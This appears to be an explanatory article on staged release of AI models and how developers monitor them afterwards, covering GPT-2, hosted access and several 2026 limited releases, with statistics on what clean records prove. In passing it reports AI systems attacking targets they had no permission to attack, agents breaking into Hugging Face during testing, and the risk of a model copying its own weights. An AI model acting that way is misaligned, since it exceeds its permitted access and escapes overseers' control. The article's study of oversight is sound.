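# How staged release of AI systems is monitored and evaluated after deployment

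## What staged release is and where it came from

Staged release is the practice of making an AI system available to successively wider groups of people, or in successively stronger versions, with time in between to learn from what happens. A developer might give access to a few hundred researchers in March, paying customers in May and everybody else in July. Each of those periods is a stage, defined by who has access, to what, and under which limits. The waiting is only worthwhile if what the developer learns in one stage can change, delay or stop the next.

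Developers learn from a stage through monitoring and post-deployment evaluation. Monitoring is the continuing collection of evidence about a released system's behaviour, use and failures, such as a weekly count of banned accounts. Post-deployment evaluation is a planned study, with a stated question and method, of a system already in use. For example, a company might study whether pupils who use its tutoring system get better at algebra than pupils who don't.

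Developers also test their models before any outsider can use them, but these tests can miss problems that appear in use. Testers are few, have a deadline, and work through tasks chosen in advance, while users bring tasks that nobody anticipated. Some users are attackers, who can keep trying for months and learn ways round a model's refusals that did not exist when testing finished. A laboratory test can show that a model is able to help an attacker, but not which attackers will use it. Deployers, the organisations that build the model into their own services, expose it to customers and documents the developer may never see. OpenAI (2024), in a comment to the US government on open model weights, described "a limit to what we can learn in a lab". OpenAI sells access to its models and so has good reason to favour learning from use, but the comment also gives an example. Working with Microsoft,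 the company found several state-backed groups using its GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 models to help with cyberattacks.

A staged release that begins with the first outside user also starts too late to address some risks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, warns in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a model could sabotage research or copy its own weights off company hardware while staff are still training it or using it in-house.

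### GPT-2, February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given an opening, it could continue for a page or more in prose that felt close to human, though it repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed uses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and phishing. OpenAI therefore published a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

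At that point there was a promise to discuss the strategy publicly six months later, but no plan to release in stages. An update in May introduced the term "staged release" for what eventually became a four-stage process. It defined the term as the gradual release of a family of models over time, so that people could assess the models, discuss what they meant for society and evaluate the effects after each stage.

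| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Sampling code and a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and a first attempt at detecting them |
| August | 774 million | A technical report, and a legal agreement that others could reuse for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A trained detector and an updated report |

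(The earliest posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. They are the same models.)

OpenAI published no expansion criteria, meaning conditions set in advance for widening access. The May update instead listed factors: how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how soon other groups might build and publish the same thing, evidence of use "in the wild", expert guesses about unobservable uses, and how much people wanted the models for good purposes. In August OpenAI said it planned to publish the full model within a few months. It said a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774 million parameter model might change this plan, but did not say how much misuse that would take.

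The research partnerships were the best part of the design. Four research groups received both the 774 million parameter model and the unreleased full model, so they could study a stage before its public release. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied what extremists could do with the model, and the University of Oregon studied bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still work after someone fine-tunes the model, or trains it further on a narrower body of text.

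The Cornell work first found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had hand-picked some of the GPT-2 samples to imitate a real disinformation operation, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's output. In the post releasing the 774 million parameter model, OpenAI wrote that results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

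By November, Cornell had scores for three of the model sizes. On a scale of ten, readers gave the 355 million parameter model 6.07, the 774 million one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small size of the last increase, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the full model. That comparison is reasonable because the 774 million parameter model was already public, so what mattered was how much the full one added. But OpenAI had itself released the 774 million parameter model in August, and the increase from the model it released in May is 0.84 points. A developer that compares each stage only with the one before it can approve a series of small increases that add up to a large one.

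Detection went less well. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had said in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or better. That difference greatly affects how many human posts are wrongly flagged. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and that the detector is right 95% of the time on both machine and human text. It would catch 95 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag 495 human ones, so people would have written about five in six of the flagged posts. At 99.9%, it would catch nearly all of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag about ten human ones. OpenAI concluded that detectors needed to be supplemented with human judgment and data about where a text came from. It still published its detector to help researchers, and admitted that this would also help people trying to evade it.

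OpenAI looked for people discussing misuse of GPT-2, people writing code or instructions for misuse, and people misusing the model. It found some discussion of spam and phishing, but found no such code or instructions and no actual misuse. The Middlebury group meanwhile showed that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and generating synthetic propaganda for each ideology.

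I think most readers would conclude little from OpenAI's report of "no strong evidence of misuse" once they considered what OpenAI was in a position to observe.

OpenAI had published the weights, so people could run the model on their own machines, and the company had no record of what they did with it. It could read what people wrote in public, but careful spammers would not describe their methods there. In its November post, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It was less guarded in its 2024 comment, where it said it had the confidence to publish the full weights because it had not observed misuse.

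OpenAI also could not establish whether the delay had prevented any harm. Its report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), presents staging as a way to gain time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. Other groups used that time to catch up. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. By November, others had released larger models, and OpenAI completed its staged release partly to give the field one full example to study.

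Opinion at the time split on much the same point. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued that withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary for safety and bad for research. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Vanya Cohen, who had built an open copy of the model, said that secrecy slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release had done little good because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Later, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended audits during a staged release and proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, because auditors who depend on the developer for access may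 fear losing it if they publish something unflattering.

### From published weights to hosted models

OpenAI could not reverse any stage of GPT-2's release because it published open weights, which are model parameters that the developer cannot recall once they are available for download. After each stage, OpenAI could only decide whether to withhold the next one.

Instead of publishing the weights of its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI kept them on its own computers and let customers use the model through an API, which lets other software send it text and get text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: money, the cost of running such large models, and control over access. It felt that, since nobody could predict what people would do with the model, it was safer to "broaden access over time" than to publish something whose access nobody could adjust afterwards. The service opened as a private beta.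 Before a customer's application could go live, OpenAI asked how open-ended it was, who would use it and what the customer planned to do about misuse. It said it would cut off harassment, spam and similar uses, and it named constraints that could make an application safer, such as filters, limits on length and a person checking the output. The waiting list lasted about seventeen months, until November 2021, when Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Gets a Little Bit More Open* (2021) reported that OpenAI had dropped it after adding safety features.

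A stage was a model size for GPT-2, but for a hosted model it can now be a list of approved users, a set of tools switched on or off, a stricter or looser set of safeguards, or a cap on the volume of requests. The developer can later tighten any of these or carry out a rollback, which means replacing a released version with an earlier one. In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) describes the general approach, in which the developer restricts how people use the system and stops them from modifying it to escape the restrictions. Both are easier when the model runs in the developer's cloud than on the user's own hardware.

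Hosting also changes what the developer can see. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI says it could disrupt the state-backed groups only because they had to use its servers. With downloaded weights, they could have run the model without going through OpenAI. For narrow open models, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, suggests reading user feedback in public code repositories and forums. OpenAI was in roughly that position with GPT-2. Users can also often remove the safeguards from open weights, so OpenAI's comment asks developers to test, before publishing, what a malicious user could make of the model by fine-tuning it. If developers discover a problem after release, they can use what they learn in the next model but can't remove the problem from copies already downloaded.

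A developer can combine the two methods by hosting a model first and publishing its weights later, provided the weights don't leak in between. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened. According to the same paper, substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years, so the leak removed nearly all the time the first stage was meant to provide.

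In all these cases, the developer decides when a stage ends. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes giving that decision to regulators, who would administer tiers of access based on the user's purpose.

### Whether staging adds anything

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about the safety practices of AI companies, doubts that staging the release of a hosted model does much to prevent misuse by people outside the company. In *Staged release*, he notes that the term has grown vague since GPT-2 and can now mean releasing a weaker version first, releasing to a small number of users first, or releasing with some functions switched off. He argues that new models rarely advance the frontier by much, and that small advances hardly need a gradual release. He also considers staging unnecessary if a developer already runs tests that draw out dangerous abilities, keeps a safety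 margin in case the tests miss some, has safeguards that hold up under attack, and monitors for misuse.

He adds that he doesn't think any company does all of this very well. Staging matters more where risk assessment is poor or safeguards are unreliable. He tentatively asks developers to first release a frontier model without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks), or to give fuller access only to trusted users or to few enough people to watch closely.

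One reply to the post objected that users normally build the scaffolding themselves, so a developer would struggle to withhold it. Others answered that a company may have better scaffolding of its own, which it could withhold at first, and that rate limits, monitoring and terms of service can block some of what users build. A further reply accepted the post's reasoning only for a model that does little more than its predecessors and has no unpatched weaknesses that somewhat broader testing would find. It added that staged release implies not publishing a model's weights straight away, which is reason enough to demand it of companies that would otherwise do so.

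The condition about unpatched weaknesses is the part of his argument most open to objection. A developer can't know from its own tests that they missed nothing, and a small release is one of the easier ways to find out. Staging is partly a check on whether the other protections work, so a developer can't safely skip it by assuming they do. His argument also leaves out harms that don't involve misuse, such as bias, which OpenAI was studying during the GPT-2 release.

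Stein-Perlman's first observation has weakened since he wrote it, at least for hacking. *Staged release* says that the case for staging will grow once fairly small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. In 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model through a programme called Project Glasswing, and *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard* claims that access to Mythos produced a visible spike in cybersecurity capabilities. That claim comes from an advocate of making limited release standard and covers only one field, so it doesn't show that releases in general now make large jumps. But misuse depends on particular abilities, and a model that is only modestly better overall can be much better at breaking into computers. Stein-Perlman's request already covers such a model, since he applies it to any that is plausibly better than every other released model at some task useful for misuse.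 For a routine update that adds no such ability, his doubts are still reasonable, provided the company's other protections are as good as it believes.

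## Choosing the stages and who gets access first

The settings for each release stage of a hosted model, such as who gets access and which safeguards stay on, limit the damage a fault can do. They also determine what the developer can learn, because the developer can't observe how the model handles a task that no user in that stage could attempt.

### What a developer can vary

Many of the examples from 2026 come from trusted-access programmes, which give vetted organisations models or capabilities that the public doesn't get. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of Daybreak, the company's programme for people who defend computer systems. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models with fewer restrictions on security work. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research, including writing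 exploits (working attacks) to confirm that a flaw is real. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, requires legal statements from them, monitors them and restricts what they may use the models for.

OpenAI compared the tiers on a set of requests for advanced hacking help, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, then its main general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with the ordinary safeguards on. With Blue access, where OpenAI removes the external filters that screen requests, Sol completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialist model in Red, completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests because Sol itself had learned to refuse them. A developer that had only monitored the fully protected version couldn't have known whether the filters or the model's training was blocking the requests. OpenAI ran this comparison in-house, but a developer could also change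 the filters between release stages and monitor real requests.

Switching safeguards off for vetted users also means that those users can't show how often the safeguards block legitimate work. Blue customers, for example, can't report wrongful blocks by the public filters, because those filters don't apply to them. For its June preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead kept safeguards on for a small group of partners and warned them to expect some wrongly blocked requests. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wanted to learn whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work.

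When a model can use tools, its developer can observe what it does, including things nobody asked for, and not only what it advises. The developer page for OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* lists web search, a hosted shell (a command line on OpenAI's machines) and computer control among the supported tools, and rules out fine-tuning. OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra came with a monitor that can halt the model partway through a task, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the monitor might wrongly halt legitimate long-running tasks. A stage limited to short chats would not have revealed that fault.

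OpenAI presents its rate limits as a way to keep the service fair and reliable, but a low cap on use also slows an attacker who gains access and keeps the number of conversations closer to what staff can review. However, problems that appear only under heavy use stay hidden until the developer raises the cap.

A developer that changes several settings at once will struggle to tell which change caused the results it sees. Between the preview of GPT-5.6 and its public release, OpenAI widened access from about 20 organisations to anyone who signed up. It also added ChatGPT to the two routes that partners had used, the API and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. If complaints about blocked requests had jumped in July, OpenAI would have had trouble telling whether the new users or the addition of ChatGPT was responsible. Changing one setting at a time makes causes easier to find, but it takes longer,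 and a company with competitors may not want to wait.

### Five limited releases in 2026

Hacking ability was the main worry in most of these releases.

| Model | Start in 2026 | First users | Stated reason for the limit | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April | About 50 organisations, chosen because much other software depends on theirs | Give defenders time; safeguards not ready for general release | About 150 more organisations after 8 weeks |
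| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 26 June | About 20 organisations approved by the US government | The government asked for it | General release after 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September | Vetted Daybreak participants | Help defenders while limiting misuse | Paying users next, with no date given beforehand; more defenders in November |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September | Testers, trusted partners and government users | More testing before a wider release | Paying users after about two weeks |
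| GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | 5 November | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Specialist model for authorised security research | All Daybreak Red customers "over the coming weeks" |

Anthropic published far more from its limited stage than the others did. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic claimed it was good enough at hacking that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Its partners in Project Glasswing included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026).

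Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Cloudflare, which runs web infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its main systems, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious. They confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious, so more than a third were false alarms or less serious than the model had estimated.

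Finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic expected many more patches to follow, since most of the usual 90 days before public disclosure remained, and thought its count missed some patches that maintainers had made without announcing them. It also acknowledged that its reports were adding to an overloaded system.

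These findings seem to have influenced the next stage. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join, including power, water and healthcare providers, which the first group had largely lacked. Anthropic also said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to getting them fixed.

The two updates contain a lot of information about the state of the world's software but little about how close Anthropic was to a safe general release. Neither reports how often partners' staff tried to misuse the model or how well any safeguards worked. Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Breakthrough* reports that, at launch, Anthropic said it would use Mythos Preview to develop safeguards that would let it release similar models widely. In its June update, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any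 other developer yet had safeguards strong enough to do so.

OpenAI set a clear question for the GPT-5.6 preview but didn't clearly answer it in its main account of the public release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the same day as that release, opens with the six most important things to know. One is that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. None reports what happened in the preview, such as how often the safeguards blocked partners' legitimate work.

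To forecast how Sol would behave with the public, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and automatically graded the replies for content its rules forbid. OpenAI predicted that Sol would break the rules about as often as GPT-5.5. This method can't show how people would have continued the conversation after Sol's reply, but it is based on what ordinary users ask, which OpenAI could not have learned from 20 selected organisations.

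OpenAI said what it would monitor after releasing Astra but set no measurable threshold for expanding access. It had rated the model "Critical" for hacking, the top level on its own scale of dangerous abilities, meaning that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would monitor how the model performed in a small group and expand access once it was confident of "the right calibration". *Path to Astra* does not say how much misuse, or how many wrongly blocked requests, would delay that expansion. It says OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. Starting too strict is sensible because a developer can unblock a request later but can't undo an exploit.

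The figures in that post come from tests before launch. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to stress that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The correction is useful, but it concerns the tests, and OpenAI appears to have published no separate account of what it learned from the first Daybreak users.

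Google publicly justified widening access to Argon mostly by describing how useful the model was. Digital Trends reports that, according to Google, Argon increased the amount of code Google's AI agents submitted internally by more than 35%, cut code rollbacks by nearly a third, and helped Chrome engineers rework hundreds of files. The article mentions no finding from the limited stage about misuse, safeguards or harmful errors.

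OpenAI published test results for GPT-6 Cyber on the day its limited stage began, so the results can't come from that stage. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) describes a test that gives the model a hard task alongside easy targets it has no permission to attack. GPT-6 Cyber attacked those targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added safety instructions, it observed no such attacks by GPT-6 Cyber.

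Feedback from an earlier stage had already influenced this line of models, though. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5-Cyber to trusted defenders, and security researchers complained that it kept refusing their requests. It completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests on which GPT-5.6-Cyber later scored 95.0%, and OpenAI says the higher completion rate addresses that feedback. Approved customers are most likely to give this kind of feedback, because refusals get in their way and they have little reason to report an answer that was too helpful.

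### Head starts and tests need different people

A limited stage can give defenders time to fix their systems before attackers get similar tools, or it can test the AI system on a small group before more people use it. Developers often describe the same stage as doing both. The two purposes call for different first users, and a stage can give defenders enough time while developers learn very little about how the AI system will perform in wider use.

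The developer should give a head start to whoever protects the most people. Flynn (2026), Google's vice-president for security and privacy, says in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that Google's Fairwind Program gives defenders an "adaptation window" to strengthen their systems, starting with governments, operators of critical infrastructure and the makers of widely used technology. The program launched on 2 September with more than 650 partners and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model built for security work. Anthropic applied similar reasoning to the second Glasswing group, estimating that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

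When early access serves as a test, the first users should resemble the people who will come later, but Fairwind's users are very unlike the public. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks applicants' security history and ethical record. Partners may give the cyber model only to their internal security teams, must track which employees use it, and may use it only for defence and research. A hospital's security team working under those rules won't ask for help with homework or confide in the model about personal problems, and it is unlikely to spend weeks trying to trick the model into writing ransomware.

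First users like these can make a system look better or worse than it will in public use. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 10% of honest security requests and 0.1% of all other honest requests. If nine in ten requests in the first stage are about security, the filter will block about 9% of all honest requests. If only one in a hundred public requests is about security, it will block about 0.2%. A developer that used the first figure as a forecast would greatly overestimate how much honest work the filter will block in public, and might loosen it unnecessarily. The first stage can also understate misuse, because vetted staff whose employers track them will make few attempts, so a low count mostly reflects the vetting.

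Vetted users can still tell a developer things that the public can't. They can distinguish a real flaw from a false alarm, as the Glasswing reviewers did, and say exactly which defensive task a filter interrupted. OpenAI tried to make up for the lack of attackers in the GPT-5.6 preview by continuing its red-teaming, in which outside experts try to break the safeguards. That helps, but hired experts may not try the same things as criminals, and red-teaming doesn't cover everyday use.

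A better design would start with two groups. Defenders would get the strongest abilities with looser safeguards, and a random sample of ordinary customers would get the version planned for the public, with its usual safeguards. That sample would have to be larger to catch rarer faults. OpenAI did part of this with Astra by separating the most advanced hacking abilities from the version meant for broad release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get those abilities at first. But TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* describes a release that began with vetted Daybreak participants, so ordinary customers were not part of the first test.

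### Who chooses the first users

The staged release of GPT-5.6 had a third purpose, to satisfy the US government. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' abilities before the launch, and said it began with a limited preview at their request. Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* says the company was waiting for approval from the Commerce Department, which was working with the White House. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation, but the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, an Associated Press report, says the administration had approved the roughly 20 customers.

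Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models before release. News agencies differ on the timing. The Associated Press describes up to 30 days of vetting before a model's public release, while a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, says developers would offer models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. A preview like GPT-5.6's could therefore take place during the government's 30 days under the AP's description, but only after the government's review under Reuters'. The framework was unfinished when the preview began, and OpenAI said it was still working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

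Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". His objection has some force, because an early customer gets weeks with a tool its competitors don't have, and an administration can favour its friends. The government was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic, and that month it had issued a directive that led the company to take its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

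But companies aren't neutral either. Google tells organisations that want to join Fairwind to contact their Google Cloud account team, and directs those that aren't yet customers to a page on getting started with Google Cloud. Glasswing's first partners included Amazon, which the Associated Press calls Anthropic's main cloud computing backer. Both arrangements suit the company choosing the participants, though there may also be good security reasons for them, since a developer can watch its own cloud more closely and Amazon runs a great deal of the internet.

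Some choices of first users are easier for outsiders to check than others. Google publishes the kinds of organisation it puts first and some of the conditions they must meet. Daybreak takes applications from individuals as well as organisations. For GPT-5.6, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI disclosed neither the names of the first users nor what kinds of organisation they were. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the government favoured anyone, or whether the 20 were similar enough to later users for the preview to be informative. A company may want to keep names private to avoid directing attackers to its partners, but OpenAI could still have said how many were banks, hospitals or software firms.

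### What waiting costs, and how long a stage should last

People outside the first group are worse off while they wait for access. Even before Astra, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. TechRadar reported that users complained when Astra reached only vetted participants, and that Altman apologised and promised broader access soon. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced security tools, but Glasswing had about 200 organisations, including its second group.

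Developers can reply that people without access still benefit. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, and everybody who runs that version gets the fixes. People without access can also use other models. Anthropic released a security tool for its business customers alongside Glasswing, and in three weeks those customers used it with the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws.

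This is a good reply for a person whose browser or operating system comes from one of the partners, but a much weaker one for a water company running old software that no partner maintains. Water was one of the industries mostly missing from the first Glasswing group. The wait also becomes harder to defend as other developers catch up. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Organisations still waiting for access at that point would face attackers who already had comparable models.

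Some stages also look too short for either purpose. GPT-5.6 went from preview to general release in 13 days, and Argon reached paying users in about two weeks. Serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks each to patch, so a head start of that length gives defenders time to begin repairs but often not to finish them.

Two weeks is long enough to catch common, obvious faults, such as a filter that keeps interrupting ordinary coding, but not harms that build up slowly. It may not even be long enough to notice a serious event. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing, and the company did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune. A similar delay would use up half of a two-week stage before anyone started investigating.

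A developer can reply that it will keep learning about the model after access widens. OpenAI said it would keep running automated attacks on GPT-5.6 throughout deployment, and a developer can always tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts. A short stage is therefore reasonable when the remaining faults are likely to be mild and quick to fix. It is harder to justify for a model that can write working exploits, because one successful attacker may do the damage before the developer notices.

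The length of a stage should therefore depend on how long it takes to answer the question the stage is meant to answer. On the first day of the GPT-5.6 preview, before any partner could have reported a problem, OpenAI announced that it planned to make the models generally available "in the coming weeks".

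## Working out how much a limited release can show

Before a stage begins, a developer can work out how much it could learn if nothing goes wrong. In a hypothetical example, a developer gives a new model to 20 organisations. Each runs 5,000 sessions, and nobody sees a serious failure in any of the 100,000. The developer expects 100 million sessions a day after general release.

### What a clean record rules out

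If the model fails seriously in a fraction p of sessions, the probability that any one session has no serious failure is 1 − p. If the sessions are independent, meaning that knowing the result of one doesn't change the probability of failure in another, the probability of no serious failures in n sessions is (1 − p)^n. The probability of seeing at least one serious failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

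| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 100,000 sessions | Failures a day at 100 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10 |

The preview would almost certainly expose a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions. It would probably miss one that occurs once in a million, and users would run into that failure about 100 times a day after public release.

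A developer that has seen no failures can still estimate how high the failure rate could plausibly be. If each of n independent sessions has probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

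For the 20 organisations, the bound is 3 in 100,000, which means there could still be up to 3,000 serious failures a day after general release. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but this preview can't establish that. To bring the bound down to ten failures a day, the developer would need 30 million clean sessions, which is 300 times what the preview supplied and about what the public would produce in the first seven hours.

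The same arithmetic applies to tests before release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied it to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that passes all of them could still fail on 0.57% of similar requests, or about one in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would get a perfect result 59% of the time.

Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, still treats clean results as evidence. At the usual 5% standard, 299 clean requests are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. A clean record can even be stronger evidence than a single failure. If a developer has 100,000 independent trials and wants to know whether the failure rate is p or half of p, a clean record is stronger evidence than one failure when p is above about 7 in a million, and weaker evidence when p is below that.

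Outsiders can't apply the formula when a developer reports "0%" without the number of trials, because the figure could mean none in 20 or four in 1,000 rounded down. Developers also define trials differently. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared published results and found that an OpenAI figure came from repeated attempts at a single task, an Anthropic figure counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and a Gemini report allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty.

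Researchers can also mistake the effect of a small sample for a finding. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes a study of how models respond when their tools occasionally break. At the three rarest failure rates, the first analysis covered 90 sets of trials in which no tool had broken. The sets were too small to catch such rare failures, but on a graph the result looked just like a real effect shrinking to zero.

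The bound also applies only to failures that somebody notices. If the 20 organisations would notice only half of all serious failures, the bound doubles to 6 in 100,000.

Sessions also differ in length, which matters for agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) models an agent's task as a chain of milestones, where a failed attempt sends the agent back only to the start of its current segment. If a harmful task has four steps and each attempt at a step succeeds one time in ten, an agent with only four attempts in total completes the task in one of every 10,000 sessions. With 40 attempts and progress saved after every step, it completes the task in 58% of sessions. The absence of harm in short sessions is therefore weak evidence that long sessions are safe.

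### Sessions that resemble each other

The rule of three calculation assumed 100,000 independent sessions, but the preview's sessions weren't independent. The 5,000 sessions at one hospital come from the same staff, using the same software on similar documents. If nothing the hospital does can trigger a particular fault, its last thousand clean sessions provide almost no evidence about that fault beyond what the first thousand provided.

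Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of sessions in each organisation and r is the correlation between sessions in the same organisation. When r is 0, two sessions from one organisation are no more alike than two from different organisations, and when r is 1, every session in an organisation turns out the same way. Dividing the total number of sessions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of independent sessions that would provide the same information.

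Even a correlation of 0.01, which few people would notice in practice, gives a design effect of about 51. This reduces the effective sample size from 100,000 sessions to about 1,960 and raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3 in 100,000 to roughly 1.5 in 1,000. At 100 million sessions a day, the higher bound allows up to about 150,000 failures a day.

Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into such a formula is only a rough heuristic, because the design effect describes variance, not the chance of seeing zero failures. A better method is a beta-binomial model, which gives each organisation its own failure rate drawn from a common distribution. With the same 20 organisations and the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 4 in 10,000, or roughly 40,000 failures a day. This is about a quarter of the bound from the effective sample size, but still about 13 times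 the original bound.

The developer can't estimate r directly when there are no failures to compare. It can instead estimate r from a milder, more common fault, such as wrongly blocked requests, or assume a cautious value.

Adding organisations helps much more than adding sessions. If the original 20 ran ten times as many sessions each, the effective sample would rise only from about 1,960 to about 2,000. If the developer instead spread the original 100,000 sessions over 2,000 organisations, the design effect would fall to 1.5 and the bound to about 4 in 100,000. If a fault depends entirely on something an organisation either has or lacks, such as an unusual file format, the developer has only 20 observations and can conclude only that the fault would affect no more than about 14% of organisations.

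Published results can also be unclear about what was counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave at least one response rated as harmful to four of 328 test prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. Readers can work out the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is what matters to a user.

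These calculations also hold only for the kind of use the developer sampled. Kaur shows that zero failures on one mix of requests puts no upper limit on failures in another, unless the developer has some reason to think the two are alike. Two popular sets of test prompts resembled real chatbot queries only about a third as closely as they resembled themselves. A preview with selected partners has the same weakness, because their requests may differ from those of later users.

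### Canary releases

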